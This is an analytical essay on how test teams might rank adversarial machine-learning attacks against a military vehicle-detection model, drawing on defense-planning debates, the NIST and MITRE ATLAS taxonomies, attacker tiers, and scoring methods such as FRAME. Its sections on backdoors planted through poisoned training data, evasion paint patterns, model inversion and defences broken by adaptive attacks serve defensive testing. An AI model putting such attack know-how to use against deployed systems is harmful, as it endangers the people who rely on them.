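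In a 2012 review of RAND's work on planning, Davis calls this kind of doubt "deep uncertainty", meaning that people don't know with confidence how the thing they are studying works, what the probabilities are, or how to value the outcomes. A planner thinking about wars 20 years away faces deep uncertainty, while a poker player faces the ordinary kind and should calculate the odds. The case for capabilities-based planning is therefore weaker wherever good records exist. A test team with two years of reports on how an enemy disguises its trucks is closer to the poker player than a team that wonders whether anybody has tampered with its training data.

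The same review gives a probabilistic reason to prepare for unlikely events. Any particular shock, such as the fall of the Shah of Iran or the attacks of 11 September, usually looks improbable beforehand, but at least one of the many possible shocks is very likely to happen. Suppose 30 independent shocks each have a one-in-ten chance of happening in the next decade. The chance that at least one happens is about 96 percent, yet a planner who ranks them one by one might drop all 30. Preparing separately for all 30 would cost too much, so the answer is to buy things that would help against many of them, such as reserves.

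The capability rule for choosing attacks to test ignores likelihood, so it is stricter than capabilities-based planning, the method it borrows from. A team that followed Davis would leave out implausible attacks and could give common ones extra weight.

### Three contrasts under one name

People who argue about capabilities-based and threat-based planning often mean different things. At least three contrasts are involved:

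- **Who or how.** Planners can start from a named enemy or from the ways in which any enemy might fight. This was the contrast in the 2001 defense review.
- **One scenario or many.** Planners can rely on one or two fixed wars or examine a large number of variations. This is the contrast that matters to Davis.
- **Possible or likely.** Planners can prepare for the worst that an enemy could do or for what it will probably do. This is the difference between the capability rule and the likelihood rule.

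A planner's choice on one of these doesn't settle the others. Someone can name China as the enemy and still examine a thousand versions of a war over Taiwan, or leave the enemy unnamed and plan for a single generic war, which is as narrow as any point scenario. A planner who examines a thousand cases can also estimate how likely each one is.

Davis calls the usual comparison with threat-based planning a "red herring", because capabilities-based planners worry about threats too. He says nobody seriously proposes spending nearly $400 billion a year, roughly the US defense budget at the time, to insure against the abstract possibility that some threat might arise somewhere. He objects to relying on a single bounding threat represented by one or a few point scenarios. The National Academies' *Naval Analytical Capabilities* (2005) likewise faults the earlier analysis more for its point scenarios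 than for its use of threats.

CSIS's *Bad Idea*, a 2017 commentary, goes further and calls the debate largely false. On this view, the two schools differ only in the range of threats they examine, and the labels have led people to take sides on a practical matter. The more useful question is how to divide money between weaknesses planners already know about and dangers that may or may not appear. This question is close to the choice between possible and likely attacks, and settling the argument over scenarios doesn't answer it.

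If Davis is right, the Pentagon's history is weaker evidence about the likelihood rule than it seems. The two-war standard of the 1990s was a bad guide because planners considered too few wars, not because they had estimated the probability of many wars and chosen the most likely. Davis says they even planned against larger Iraqi and North Korean forces than seemed likely to exist. A test team that scores 200 attacks by likelihood and consequence isn't repeating that mistake, though it may be making a different one.

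### When an attack is unlikely because of the defence

Davis argues more directly against planning by probability. He says planners can't decide how much of a capability is enough from the probability of a war, or even from its probability and consequences combined. The probability is often low because the United States has forces that could deal with the war. If planners cut those forces because the probability is low, it may rise.

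The error can be large. Suppose an invasion would cost a country $1 trillion, and the chance of invasion is 1 percent a year with a defending force in place but would be 20 percent without it. A planner who multiplies the current 1 percent by the cost gets an expected loss of $10 billion a year, and may decide that the force, which costs $50 billion a year, is a waste. But without the force, the expected loss would be $200 billion a year, so the force prevents $190 billion a year in expected losses.

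The example also shows that Davis slightly overstates his case. The planner got the wrong answer because the calculation used only one of the two numbers. The same multiplication with both numbers gives the right answer. Davis still has a strong point in practice, because nobody has observed the second number. The country has never been without the force, so the 20 percent is a guess, and people who want to keep the force have an incentive to guess high.

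The argument also applies to attacks on machine learning when the attacker can find out that a defence works. Suppose the developers train the model that finds vehicles in aerial images to detect vehicles under camouflage netting. The enemy notices that trucks under netting keep getting hit, and stops using it. A year later the test team finds almost no netting in recent reports and drops the netting test, although netting became rare because the defence worked. The developers then retrain the model for new terrain, and it loses the ability to detect vehicles under netting. Without the test, no one notices.

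Davis's argument applies poorly when the attacker can't see the defence. Colonel Michael Pietrucha, a critic of capabilities-based planning, wrote in USNI News in 2015 that deterrence depends on the other side believing it has nothing to gain. If the team runs a secret monitor that catches backdoors, an enemy deciding whether to poison the training data can't take it into account, so the monitor reduces the damage but not the number of attempts. Because the defence hasn't lowered the probability of an attack, Davis's argument gives no reason to distrust a low estimate. The estimate may still be poor for other reasons, such as the difficulty of detecting backdoors.

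The argument also doesn't apply to a model that has no defence yet, which is often what test teams face when they decide what to try first on a new system. If attacks on an undefended model are rare, a defence can't be the reason. Perhaps the enemy lacks the skill, or jamming the drone's radio link is cheaper. Davis gives planners a good reason to keep testing defences that work, but a much weaker reason to start with attacks that nobody seems to be making.

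Another difference is what the enemy does after a defence deters it. A government that decides not to invade its neighbor may take no other action, but an enemy that can no longer hide trucks under nets still wants to hide them, and will probably try paint, decoys or something else. An adaptive attacker learns what the defender has covered and chooses its attacks accordingly. A defence that makes one of its attacks less likely makes others more likely, so the team has to revise more than one estimate.

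### Does the list ever end?

Critics complain that capabilities-based planning can justify almost any purchase, because an enemy might someday have almost any capability. Pietrucha quotes Sharon Burke, a former assistant secretary of defense, who said the term meant that the Pentagon no longer knew who the enemy was but "wanted really big weapons programs, anyway".

Davis has a fair answer to the charge that capabilities-based planning licenses unlimited spending. His definition requires planners to work "within an economic framework that necessitates choice", so preparing for everything is a misuse of the method. But this doesn't determine how large the budget should be. Davis admits that the defense budget rises and falls with a widely shared sense of threat and of what the services need, and that none of this is "deductive science". This is less of a problem for a test team, because someone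 else usually sets its budget. The team needs a way to choose which attacks to test within that budget.

The 2012 RAND review describes a method that partly helps with that. Analysts first explore the scenario space broadly with a simple model, then pick a small "spanning set" of cases. An option that passes all of them should probably cope with the rest. In a study of weapons for striking distant targets quickly, analysts found that three kinds of case were enough: one tested how fast the weapon could respond, one how well the forces could find moving targets, and one whether the weapon could destroy deeply buried facilities.

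A spanning set resembles the old bounding threat because planners again assume that success in the chosen cases carries over to others. But a spanning set has several cases that are hard in different ways, and analysts are supposed to find them by exploring instead of picking the biggest enemy. The set still depends on that exploration, so if analysts overlook a kind of difficulty, none of the cases will include it.

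The Pentagon's experience suggests that the greater danger is examining too few cases. *Capabilities for Joint Analysis in the Department of Defense* (Davis, 2016), a study requested by Congress, reviews how the department had applied the idea. Officials wrote scenarios full of uncertainties, as Davis would have wanted. The Joint Staff then wrote one detailed plan for how US forces would fight in each scenario, and analysts built a large set of data and model runs around that plan. They were supposed to treat the result as a starting point and explore variations, but they rarely did, because each variation needed a new plan and new data, and many offices had to agree on both.

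In 2011 the Pentagon's program evaluation office stopped building these detailed baselines and disbanded its group for modeling whole campaigns. The services protested because they used the baselines in their own studies. Davis agreed partly with both sides. He wanted the lost capacity rebuilt with simpler models and spanning sets. Teams that test AI models on a range with real vehicles and aircraft face a similar risk. If every case takes months to arrange, they will end up with a point scenario, even if they call their method capabilities-based.

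### Enemies with habits and weaknesses

Pietrucha's main complaint is that capabilities-based planners prepare for a generic enemy, one with advanced weapons but no geography, allies, goals, preferred way of fighting or weak points. He contrasts this with AirLand Battle, the doctrine the US Army unveiled in 1981 for fighting the Soviet army in Central Europe. It drew on detailed study of that army's equipment, supply lines and likely routes. The doctrine shaped what the US Army bought and how it trained, and produced the force that won the Gulf War of 1991.

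His best example is a short-range stealth fighter. It looks like an excellent purchase against a generic enemy with good air defences, and it would have been one in Europe in 1990, where there were plenty of airfields and many were protected against attack. It would be much less useful in a war with China, because the distances in the Pacific are enormous and he thinks the only practical base for such aircraft is Okinawa, which is well within reach of Chinese missiles. A long-range bomber with a heavy payload would do better there.

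This argument works well against the 2001 review's slogan about how an enemy might fight rather than who it is, but less well against Davis, whose six categories include bases, allies, terrain and enemy strategy. A planner who varied the number of usable airfields would discover the fighter's problem without starting from China, but someone would still have to think of varying it, and people who study a real map are more likely to do that. Davis concedes something similar when he says that planners need real or realistic scenarios to be concrete, and that people have better ideas when they take the scenario seriously.

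Pietrucha also lists adversaries that capabilities-based planning failed to deter, including al Qaeda, the Taliban, Russia and North Korea. The list is weak evidence against the approach, because focusing on Russia by name did not deter it either. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, four years after the Pentagon had named Russia and China as the central concerns of its strategy.

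The objection is still partly right. Planners who look for options that work fairly well in many wars will tend to pass over an option that works extremely well in one, so they may never exploit a weakness specific to the enemy in that war. The same applies to defending a model. A team that tests a model against a dozen generic camouflage patterns may learn little about how it performs against the particular netting that one army has in its warehouses, though the team could find out about that netting by asking an intelligence officer.

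In a 2007 paper, Davis advised Congress to require separate assessments of observed and inferred enemy capabilities. He worried about inventing threats out of paranoia, but also about ignoring threats that nobody has seen yet but that people could reasonably expect. A test team could likewise keep one list of attacks that an enemy has used and another of attacks that it could probably carry out. Nobody could then present a guess as an observed attack, though the team would still have to decide how to divide its budget between the two lists.

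## How would a capability rule choose attacks to test?

A test team can apply the capability rule by adapting Davis's scenario space from wars to attacks. The team lists what attackers might want, know, reach and afford, and combines these into cases. It then removes the cases its chosen adversary could not carry out, ranks the rest by damage, and tests the most damaging first until the money runs out.

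The first two steps are mostly clerical, because researchers have already published good catalogues of attacks. It is much harder to decide what the adversary can do and to compare different kinds of damage.

### Building the cases

For the model that finds vehicles, the team can take its categories from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, which is the NIST taxonomy. They divide attacks on models of this type by goal:

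- **Integrity.** The attacker makes the model give wrong answers, such as missing a tank.
- **Availability.** The attacker stops people from getting answers in time. In an "energy-latency" attack, for example, it sends inputs that make the model slow or power-hungry.
- **Privacy.** The attacker learns about the model or its training data.

They also list six capabilities. Five are kinds of access: to the training data, the model, the source code, the inputs of the deployed model, and the model's answers to queries. The sixth, which they call "label limit", is a restriction that applies to attackers who can change the training pictures but not the labels. It describes the vehicle-finder's enemy well, because that enemy decides what its vehicles look like when a drone photographs them, but the developers' own staff label the pictures.

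The team can sort attackers' knowledge into the white-box, gray-box and black-box levels, where white-box attackers may also know which defences the developers have added. If it sorts resources into three levels too, it gets 3 goals × 5 kinds of access × 3 levels of knowledge × 3 levels of resources, or 135 combinations. Some make no sense, since an attacker who controls the model file must know something about the model. Others contain dozens of variants.

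A second catalogue, ATLAS, comes from MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation that works mainly for the US government. MITRE compiles it from real attacks and realistic demonstrations by security teams. Vassilev and colleagues sort finished attacks, but ATLAS also covers the steps that lead up to them, such as training a substitute model to practise on.

That can help the team notice cases it would otherwise miss. According to MITRE's *Physical Environment Access*, an adversary can influence a model by reaching the place where its data is collected, which for the vehicle-finder means any road the drone flies over. MITRE's *Physical Countermeasures* lists printed patterns, disguises and decoys, as well as laser pointers and light bulbs for disrupting the sensor. An enemy could therefore attack the vehicle-finder by dazzling the drone's camera, perhaps without knowing that the vehicle-finder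 exists.

### A catalogue is not a ranking

ATLAS held about 101 techniques in May 2026, or about 170 with sub-techniques, according to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*. That total was 112 the previous September, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes an expansion to cover language models and AI agents, so many of the additions matter little to a model that draws boxes around trucks. The team still can't just work down the list, because the techniques aren't ranked.

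Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Their taxonomy "deliberately leaves aside" how organisations should make decisions in light of the attacks. They also do not recommend how much risk to accept, because that depends on what the system is for.

MITRE has added something that looks more like a ranking. Since September 2025, each technique in ATLAS has had a maturity level:

- **Feasible:** it has worked in a research setting.
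- **Demonstrated:** it has worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system.
- **Realized:** an attacker has used it in a real incident.

Cunningham and Dotter say that a filter based on these levels helps users prioritize. But the levels measure how much evidence there is for a technique, not how much harm it does. A team that tested every "realized" technique first would nearly be following the likelihood rule. Under the capability rule, maturity is useful mainly as evidence of whether an enemy could carry out an attack. If the attack has worked on a realistic system, the team needs a good reason to say that a competent enemy couldn't do it. If it has worked only in a laboratory, it is less clear whether an enemy could.

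A technique also isn't a test by itself. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) calls ATT&CK, the older MITRE catalogue on which ATLAS is modelled, a vocabulary for describing attackers, not a method of testing. The paper counts a bad output as a successful attack only if there is a defined attacker, a feasible path, an observable change in what the system does, and a violated "operational objective", meaning something the system is meant to achieve.

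For the vehicle-finder, the objective might be that an analyst learns of an armored column in time to act. An attack that hides one truck out of 40 makes the model less accurate, but the analyst still sees the column. An attack that hides 35 would probably keep the analyst from learning of the column in time. Comparing each attack with the objective gives the team a way to write down each case and a rough scale of damage. Because models can behave inconsistently, Allahbakhsh and colleagues want testers to report how often an attack works and under what conditions, not just that it worked once.

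### Deciding what the adversary can do

Without a limit on the adversary, the team would strike out nothing, because some imaginable enemy could do almost anything on the list.

One way to set a limit comes from the Defense Science Board's *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013). The board, a committee of outside advisers to the defense secretary, ranked computer attackers in six tiers by skill and resources:

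- **Tiers I and II** exploit weaknesses that are already public. Tier I attackers run other people's tools, and Tier II attackers can write some of their own.
- **Tiers III and IV** discover new weaknesses. Tier IV consists of larger, well-funded teams working for states or criminals.
- **Tiers V and VI** create weaknesses in systems that didn't have them, for example by altering a chip before delivery. They can spend billions of dollars and many years. Tier VI adds spies, bribery and physical access, and can run many such operations at once.

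The board thought that only a few countries, such as the United States, China and Russia, had reached the top two tiers.

These tiers fit attacks on machine learning imperfectly. They measure skill with computers, which an enemy doesn't need to throw a net over a truck. The team therefore has to record physical access separately. A militia might be in Tier I for computer attacks and still have complete control over how its own vehicles look. Attacks can also move down the tiers, because once somebody publishes a tool, people who could never have written it can use it. Vassilev and colleagues mention free tools for poisoning image collections that were developed to help artists protect their copyright.

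The board warned that advanced attackers use the simplest method that will work, partly to keep their best methods hidden. A tier therefore marks the upper limit of what an attacker can do, and a team preparing for Tier VI has to keep the Tier I attacks on its list. The board also warned that states sometimes work through proxies and lend them better tools. A limit based on what a militia can do alone may be too low if the militia has a sponsor.

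Operators of nuclear power plants have used a similar limit for decades. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines a "design basis threat", a description of the attackers that a plant's guards must be able to defeat, including their training, weapons and vehicles, and whether an insider helps them. The public version leaves out the exact numbers. Mock attackers then stage assaults within those limits, and inspectors judge whether the guards would have protected the plant. Operators don't have to defend against an attack by an enemy state, because that is the government's job.

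The advantage of a design basis threat is that it sets a test a defender can fail. Inspectors can find out whether a plant's guards stop a particular group with particular equipment, but not whether the plant is secure against everything. A design basis threat for the vehicle-finder might be ten engineers with a year to work, pictures from a similar sensor and a model taken from a crashed drone, but no insider among the developers. The team can then quickly strike out most of the cases that are impossible for this group, and two teams should strike out roughly the same ones.

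### The limit is an intelligence judgement

Under the capability rule, the team doesn't have to guess what an enemy will do, but somebody still has to judge what the enemy can do and may have poor evidence for it. The Defense Science Board called US intelligence on the most capable attackers "inadequate". It wanted the intelligence agencies to learn more about those attackers' tools, organisations and leaders, as well as their intentions.

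The board's best example of the problem is a set of Soviet devices in sixteen IBM electric typewriters at the US embassy in Moscow and the mission in Leningrad. Between 1976 and 1984, they transmitted nearly every keystroke to a nearby listening post. The Americans learned of them only because a friendly intelligence service tipped them off. About 25 National Security Agency engineers, working six days a week with X-ray equipment, then needed months to find the devices and work out what they did. The devices contained circuits of a design the engineers had never seen.

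The Soviets had hidden so many microphones in American buildings that US officials assumed they used only microphones. Anyone who had drawn up a design basis threat for the embassy in 1975 would probably have left out bugged typewriters. The omission would have looked like a judgement about what the Soviets could do, but it would have been based on what they usually did. A test team makes the same mistake if it rules out poisoning because nobody has caught this enemy doing it, which is rather weak evidence that the enemy can't.

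Setting the limit as high as possible doesn't solve the problem either. The board thought that defending every military system against the top tiers was neither feasible nor affordable. It suggested protecting only a small part of the force to that standard, perhaps 20 aircraft out of a fleet of hundreds, and keeping those aircraft separate from the rest. A department with many models could similarly set a Tier VI limit for the few whose failure would be disastrous and a lower limit for the others. The choice of limits therefore depends on the budget as well as on the enemy.

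### Ranking the cases

Suppose intelligence officers rate the enemy's computer skills at Tier IV and assume it has captured a drone with the model on board. The team lists six cases. The tiers and the order in this table are invented to show how the rule works.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Lowest tier | Worst result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor planted by a bribed labeller | Control of training pictures and labels | VI | Marked vehicles vanish on a day the enemy chooses | Strike out |
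| Paint pattern designed on the captured model | Control of the input, full knowledge | III | A whole column goes unseen | Test first |
| Strangely altered vehicles shown to the drone before retraining | Influence over training pictures but not labels | III | The next version misses one type of vehicle | Test second |
| Recovery of training pictures from the captured model | The model file | III | The enemy learns what the military has photographed | Test third |
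| Scenes that slow the model down | Control of the input, some knowledge | III | Boxes for one area arrive too late | Test fourth |
| Netting | Control of the input | I | Some vehicles go unseen some of the time | Test last |

If the officers raise the limit to Tier VI, the team has to test the backdoor first instead of striking it out. With a budget for two tests, the team would then drop the retraining case. A single judgement about whether the enemy can recruit a labeller therefore changes half the test programme. The team could rank the tests under each limit and look for those that come near the top both times, as the paint pattern does here.

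Whether to strike out the backdoor also depends on how the developers built their training set. If they labelled all their own pictures on a closed network, the enemy needs an insider, but if they started from a large public collection, the enemy may only need to get altered pictures into it. Vassilev and colleagues point out that many such collections are lists of links to pictures on other people's servers, so no single organisation controls them. The same backdoor could then be within reach of a much lower tier, so the team shouldn't strike it out until it knows where the data came from.

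Damage is hard to compare across goals. The table ranks a missed vehicle type above leaked training pictures, but a commander might reverse the order if the pictures revealed his or her secret surveillance of a third country. The team needs someone who understands the mission to decide the ranking.

How a team ranks attacks with the same goal also depends on how it measures damage. *Advancing the Research and Development of Assured Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Shipp, Clouse and colleagues, 2020) describes the plans of a working group from the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. The group wanted to know when the percentage risk of an attack is the best measure and when a single rare catastrophe matters more. It raised this question about computer networks, but the question also applies to vehicles. One paint pattern might cut the model's detection rate for every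 truck from 90 to 70 percent, while another might hide only one type of missile launcher. If launchers are rare, the second pattern hardly changes the average detection rate, yet it could lead to far more deaths. The capability rule ranks attacks by their worst result, so the team should score the launcher separately.

Shipp and colleagues also complained that most research on defences dealt only with the model, when every stage from data collection to deployment needs protection. Ranking attacks by damage can recreate that imbalance. Ten versions of the most effective paint pattern may all do more harm than the worst poisoning attack, and a team that follows the ranking will then spend its whole budget testing paint patterns. It would do better to group similar attacks and test the most harmful one in each group before testing the others.

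The team also shouldn't assume that more sophisticated attacks do more damage. The Defense Science Board reported that the Pentagon's own mock attackers always got into its networks with Tier I and II methods, some of them downloaded from the internet. They often disrupted exercises so badly that the organisers had to start again without the intrusion. If a simple attack and a sophisticated one do equal damage, it makes sense to test the simple one first, since more enemies can carry it out. This takes some account of likelihood, but only to break ties.

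### A test that starts from a captured model

Some military researchers already test in this way. In *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline*, Shumaker, Carpenter and colleagues (2025) start from the possibility that an enemy captures a deployed model, and ask how much the enemy could then learn about the pictures used to train it. They don't estimate how likely capture is. The US Military Academy at West Point sponsored the work, and one of the researchers is based there.

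Inversion is awkward to test because the recovered images are often hard to interpret. One person sees a tank and another sees a smear, and nobody has time to look at thousands of them. The researchers therefore automated the judging. Their software attacks the model repeatedly until it has a set of reconstructed images for each class of object. A second model, which can describe pictures in words, writes a caption for each one. The software then calculates four scores from 0 to 100, which the researchers call "losses". A higher score means that the model has given away more:

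- **Quality loss:** how often an independently trained model puts the reconstructed image in the right class.
- **Feature loss:** how often the caption alone is enough to work out the class.
- **Label loss:** how often software that matches images to words picks the right label for the images.
- **Model stealing loss:** how well the attacker's own model does on the original training pictures after it has learned from the reconstructed ones.

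The average of the four is the model's overall risk. An average below 55 counts as low, 55 to 65 as medium, and above 65 as high.

The researchers first tried this on models that recognise ten kinds of everyday object, repeating each test 30 times. The risk clearly varied with the model's design, with VGG16, an older one, rated high, MobileNetV2 medium and ResNet50 low. Reconstructing 100 images per class instead of ten didn't raise the risk, so a team can use ten and save computation. With a different captioning model, ResNet50 scored 55.88, just inside the medium band, so a model's risk category can depend on which captioning model is used.

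The average can also mislead. A slower attack, which took about 48 hours in its longest version, did better than the quick one on quality and model stealing. Its average score against VGG16 was still lower, at 60.72, because the quick attack did so much better on labels. A team that looked only at the average would conclude that the slower, more thorough attack was less dangerous.

The military trial used pictures of five classes of vehicle: tanks, self-propelled artillery, air defence vehicles and two families of armored troop carrier. The overall risk was 40.94, well inside the low band. Quality loss was 100, while the other three scores were between about 15 and 26. Random guessing among five classes would be right about 20 percent of the time, so an attacker would have learned very little by those three measures. The researchers say quality loss was so high because their process keeps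 only images that the target model classifies correctly.

They then made the attack stronger by training their image generator and captioning software on the target's own training pictures. The risk rose to 46.04, which is still low. No real enemy would be in this position, since an attacker who already had the pictures wouldn't need to recover them. The result is still useful as an upper bound, because a real attacker using the same method should recover less.

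The low scores shouldn't reassure a team too much. The researchers think they were low partly because the target model identified only about 70 percent of new pictures correctly. If they are right, a better model could leak more, so developers who improve the vehicle-finder should repeat the test. The trial also used classifiers, while the vehicle-finder is a detector.

The bigger difficulty for the capability rule is that the score measures leakage, not damage. A commander can't tell from a score of 46 whether the enemy can identify a secret surveillance target. The team can use the scores to choose between two model designs, but it can't directly compare a score with the number of tanks that a paint pattern hides.

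### Why a fixed list of attacks is a point scenario

If the team reuses its ranked list of known attacks every year, the list becomes a point scenario, which specifies in advance exactly what the enemy will do. The developers can then prepare for those attacks and no others, and the model's score can rise every year even if the model gets no harder to fool. The team will still be tempted to keep the list, because everyone can compare this year's model with last year's and the contractor knows what to expect.

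Researchers who defend image classifiers would repeatedly propose a defence, show that it stopped the standard attacks, and publish it. Then somebody would design an attack for that particular defence. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner studied defences that hid the information attackers use to work out how to change a picture. They broke several by approximating that information. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 more defences with attacks designed for each one. They recommended that anyone proposing a defence test it against such adaptive attacks, not only against well-known ones.

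The defences had passed their original tests, which were fair but covered only attackers who didn't react to the defence. Methods that detect doctored pictures instead of resisting them did no better. Carlini and Wagner got past ten of them, and later work found that reliable detection is as difficult as building a defence.

Not everything failed. Summing up the field in 2025, Vassilev and colleagues named three kinds of defence that had held up:

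- **Adversarial training:** developers attack the model while training it and teach it the right answers. It usually makes the model less accurate on ordinary pictures, and it takes a lot of computing.
- **Randomized smoothing:** the model looks at many copies of a picture with random noise added, and gives the most common answer. Developers can prove that no change below a certain size will alter that answer, but only for some pictures.
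- **Formal verification:** software proves mathematically that the model's output stays within set bounds. The computing costs are high.

Adversarial training is limited by the attacks that developers use in it, so it has some of the weakness of a fixed list. The other two come closer to what Davis wanted, because a proof covers a whole region of cases rather than a few points in it. But that region may be the wrong one for the vehicle-finder, because a proof about small changes to a picture doesn't cover a tank with a completely different coat of paint.

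Vassilev and colleagues still see the pattern from 2018 and 2020 in newer work, where new defences often look very strong and then quickly fail against attacks their designers hadn't foreseen. They attribute this partly to how difficult and slow it is to try seriously to break one's own defence. The evidence comes mostly from laboratory attackers who knew exactly how the defence worked, and an enemy in the field may know much less.

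The team can keep the fixed list for checking, after each retraining, that the model hasn't lost a defence, since rerunning the old attacks takes little work. For the cases at the top of the ranking, the team needs people who know how the defence works and are free to change the attack when the first attempt fails. They will get through far fewer cases in a year than a script would.

The design basis threat should apply to these testers too, so if the team has set the limit at Tier IV, the testers should have roughly the skills, time and access of a Tier IV enemy. If their attacks fail, the team hasn't shown that the model is secure, and Vassilev and colleagues doubt that testing alone could show that for many models. But they think testing can make an attack too difficult or too expensive for many would-be attackers. Under the capability rule, the team wants to put every seriously damaging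 attack beyond the means of its chosen adversary.

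## How would a likelihood rule choose attacks to test?

A team using the likelihood rule can start from the same list of attacks as before and score each one by multiplying its likelihood by its harm. The arithmetic takes minutes, but estimating the likelihoods is much harder, and some risk analysts doubt that a defender can sensibly assign a probability to a choice an enemy has not yet made.

### Scoring the list

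NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012) gives US federal agencies guidance on this kind of scoring and covers computer systems of every kind. NIST treats risk as a function of how bad an event would be and how likely it is, and in 2025 it still advised organisations to record both when setting priorities.

NIST splits the likelihood of a deliberate attack into two estimates. FAIR Institute's *Fixing NIST 800-30*, a critique by promoters of a rival method, explains the split with an attack that floods a website with traffic. The analyst first estimates how likely somebody is to launch the attack, then how likely the attack is to take the site down once launched. The analyst combines the two into an overall likelihood and estimates the harm separately.

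A test team can measure the second half by attacking its own model. The first half depends on the enemy, whom NIST describes in terms of capability, intent and targeting.

Suppose the team scores three attacks on the vehicle-finder for the coming year and measures harm in vehicles missed. All the figures are invented.

| Attack | Chance the enemy tries it | Chance it then works | Vehicles missed if it works | Score |
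|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paint pattern | 20% | 50% | 400 | 40 |
| Netting | 90% | 30% | 100 | 27 |
| Backdoor | 1% | 50% | 3,000 | 15 |

The team tests the paint pattern first and the backdoor last. But if the chance of a backdoor is 3 percent instead of 1, its score rises to 45 and it moves to the top. An intelligence officer probably could not tell those two chances apart. An error of the same size for netting, such as 88 percent instead of 90, would not change the order. The ranking is therefore least reliable for rare attacks that would do great harm, which are the ones people most want to know about.

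Many teams rate likelihood and harm with words such as "low" and "very high" instead of percentages. They then look up each pair of words in a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and harm along the other, or turn the words into numbers and multiply them. NIST's guide doesn't prescribe a formula for combining the values, so the team has to pick one, and that choice can reverse the ranking of attacks.

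Suppose the raters call netting very high in likelihood and low in harm, and the paint pattern moderate in both. If the team numbers the five levels from 1 to 5, netting scores 5 × 2 = 10 and the paint pattern 3 × 3 = 9, so netting comes first. NIST's own numbers for the five levels, as the website Rolling Thunder Security lists them, are 0, 2, 5, 8 and 10. With those, netting scores 10 × 2 = 20 and the paint pattern 5 × 5 = 25, so the paint pattern comes first. The ranking changes even though the ratings are the same, because the raters only put the levels in order, and the multiplication depends on distances between levels that they never gave. NIST's numbers also give any attack with a "very low" likelihood a score of zero, however much harm it would do.

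There are few records of real attacks on military models, so the team has to estimate likelihoods from several sources. Intelligence reports can show how often an enemy uses netting, but they reveal much less about attacks designed to stay hidden. Published experiments give success rates, but researchers choose attacks for scientific interest, so the number of papers on an attack doesn't show how often enemies use it. For the rest, the team depends on expert judgement. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Focus on high priority threats(?)* suggests checking whether raters agree with each other and with their own earlier answers. It also warns that people tend to prioritise the threats that come to mind first and never return to the ones they set aside. More complex mathematics still depends on these guesses. Malik, Muthalagu and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber risk quantification for adversarial machine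 learning attacks*, simulate a range of possible losses instead of a single score, but their inputs still include attack likelihoods.

### FRAME, a scoring system for attacks on machine learning

The most detailed attempt to automate this for machine learning comes from Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*. They designed it for people who know their own system well but know little about attacks on models. Such a person picks one kind of attacker, such as a customer or an employee, and fills in a questionnaire. Some questions are about access, for example how easily the attacker could alter the training data or put an object in front of a sensor. Others ask how severe each of eleven kinds of harm would be. FRAME converts the answers to numbers between 0 and 1, and calculates three quantities for each attack on a prepared list:

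- **Feasibility.** FRAME multiplies the scores for everything the attack requires, so an attack with many difficult requirements scores low. It then takes logarithms and rescales the results so that the easiest attack on the list gets 1 and the hardest gets 0.
- **Success rate.** FRAME looks up published experiments in which somebody tried the attack on a similar system. If none matches exactly, it accepts looser matches and gives them less weight.
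- **Impact.** FRAME combines the severity of all the harms the attack would cause. (The printed formula would give the most harmful attacks the lowest scores, contrary to the text around it, so Shapira and colleagues presumably meant one minus that formula.)

FRAME multiplies feasibility by success rate to get a likelihood. It does this separately for digital attacks, such as altered image files, and physical ones, such as painted trucks, then combines the two likelihoods as if they were independent probabilities. Suppose the digital likelihood is 0.5, the physical likelihood is 0.2 and the impact is 0.8. The combined likelihood is 1 − (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.2) = 0.6. Multiplying this by the impact and then by ten gives a risk score of 4.8 out of 10.

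None of these numbers measures the chance that the attacker begins the attack. FRAME covers the second half of NIST's likelihood, and the attacker's capability from the first half, but leaves out intent and targeting. Two equally easy, effective and harmful attacks get the same score even if the attacker has no use for one of them. FRAME is therefore closer to the capability rule than its vocabulary suggests. The difference is that FRAME grades how easily an attacker can carry out an attack, while the capability rule only separates attacks the attacker can carry out from those it can't.

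The rescaling also gives the hardest attack on the list a feasibility of exactly zero, so its likelihood and risk are zero too, even if the attack would be disastrous. On a list for the vehicle-finder, that attack could easily be the backdoor.

The success rates come from papers published in selected journals and conferences since 2010. Shapira and colleagues used ChatGPT-4o to extract the details, then checked 50 records by hand and rated their accuracy at 0.8 on average. Computer vision accounts for 56 percent of the publications, which helps when assessing an image model. Attacks on availability are only 4 percent of the records, so FRAME has less data for estimating how well an enemy could slow the vehicle-finder down.

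### Six trials and what the raters were judging

Shapira and colleagues tried FRAME on six working systems. Three were used in online shopping to score customers' reviews, choose the best product photograph, and judge how relevant a product was to a search. The other three filtered malicious email, steered traffic in a mobile phone network, and decided where a communications satellite should point its beams.

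An evasion attack scored highest in five of the six. In the other, the phone network, a backdoor scored highest, at 7.0. The attacker there controls infected phones, and the operator may later retrain the model on their data, so the attacker can plant a backdoor without breaking in. Retraining the vehicle-finder on pictures from operations is similar, because the enemy decides what the drone photographs.

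People who worked on each system then reviewed the five attacks that FRAME had ranked highest and broadly agreed that these were the most significant risks. Three specialists in attacks on machine learning also discussed each case and filled in a joint questionnaire. On average, they rated the rankings 9 out of 10 for accuracy. For the individual attacks, their average ratings were 9.2 for the accuracy of the score and 8.9 for relevance.

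The marks are good, but the test was weak, because the raters saw FRAME's answer before giving their own and a plausible list is easy to agree with. The system owners had also supplied part of that answer by rating the severity of each kind of harm in the questionnaire. When the owners of the review-scoring model said that wrong scores worried them most, they may have been recognising their own questionnaire answers. The specialists didn't approve everything, though. They gave an attack that recovers training data from the product-search model only 2 out of 10 for relevance, and FRAME had also scored it low, at about 1.5.

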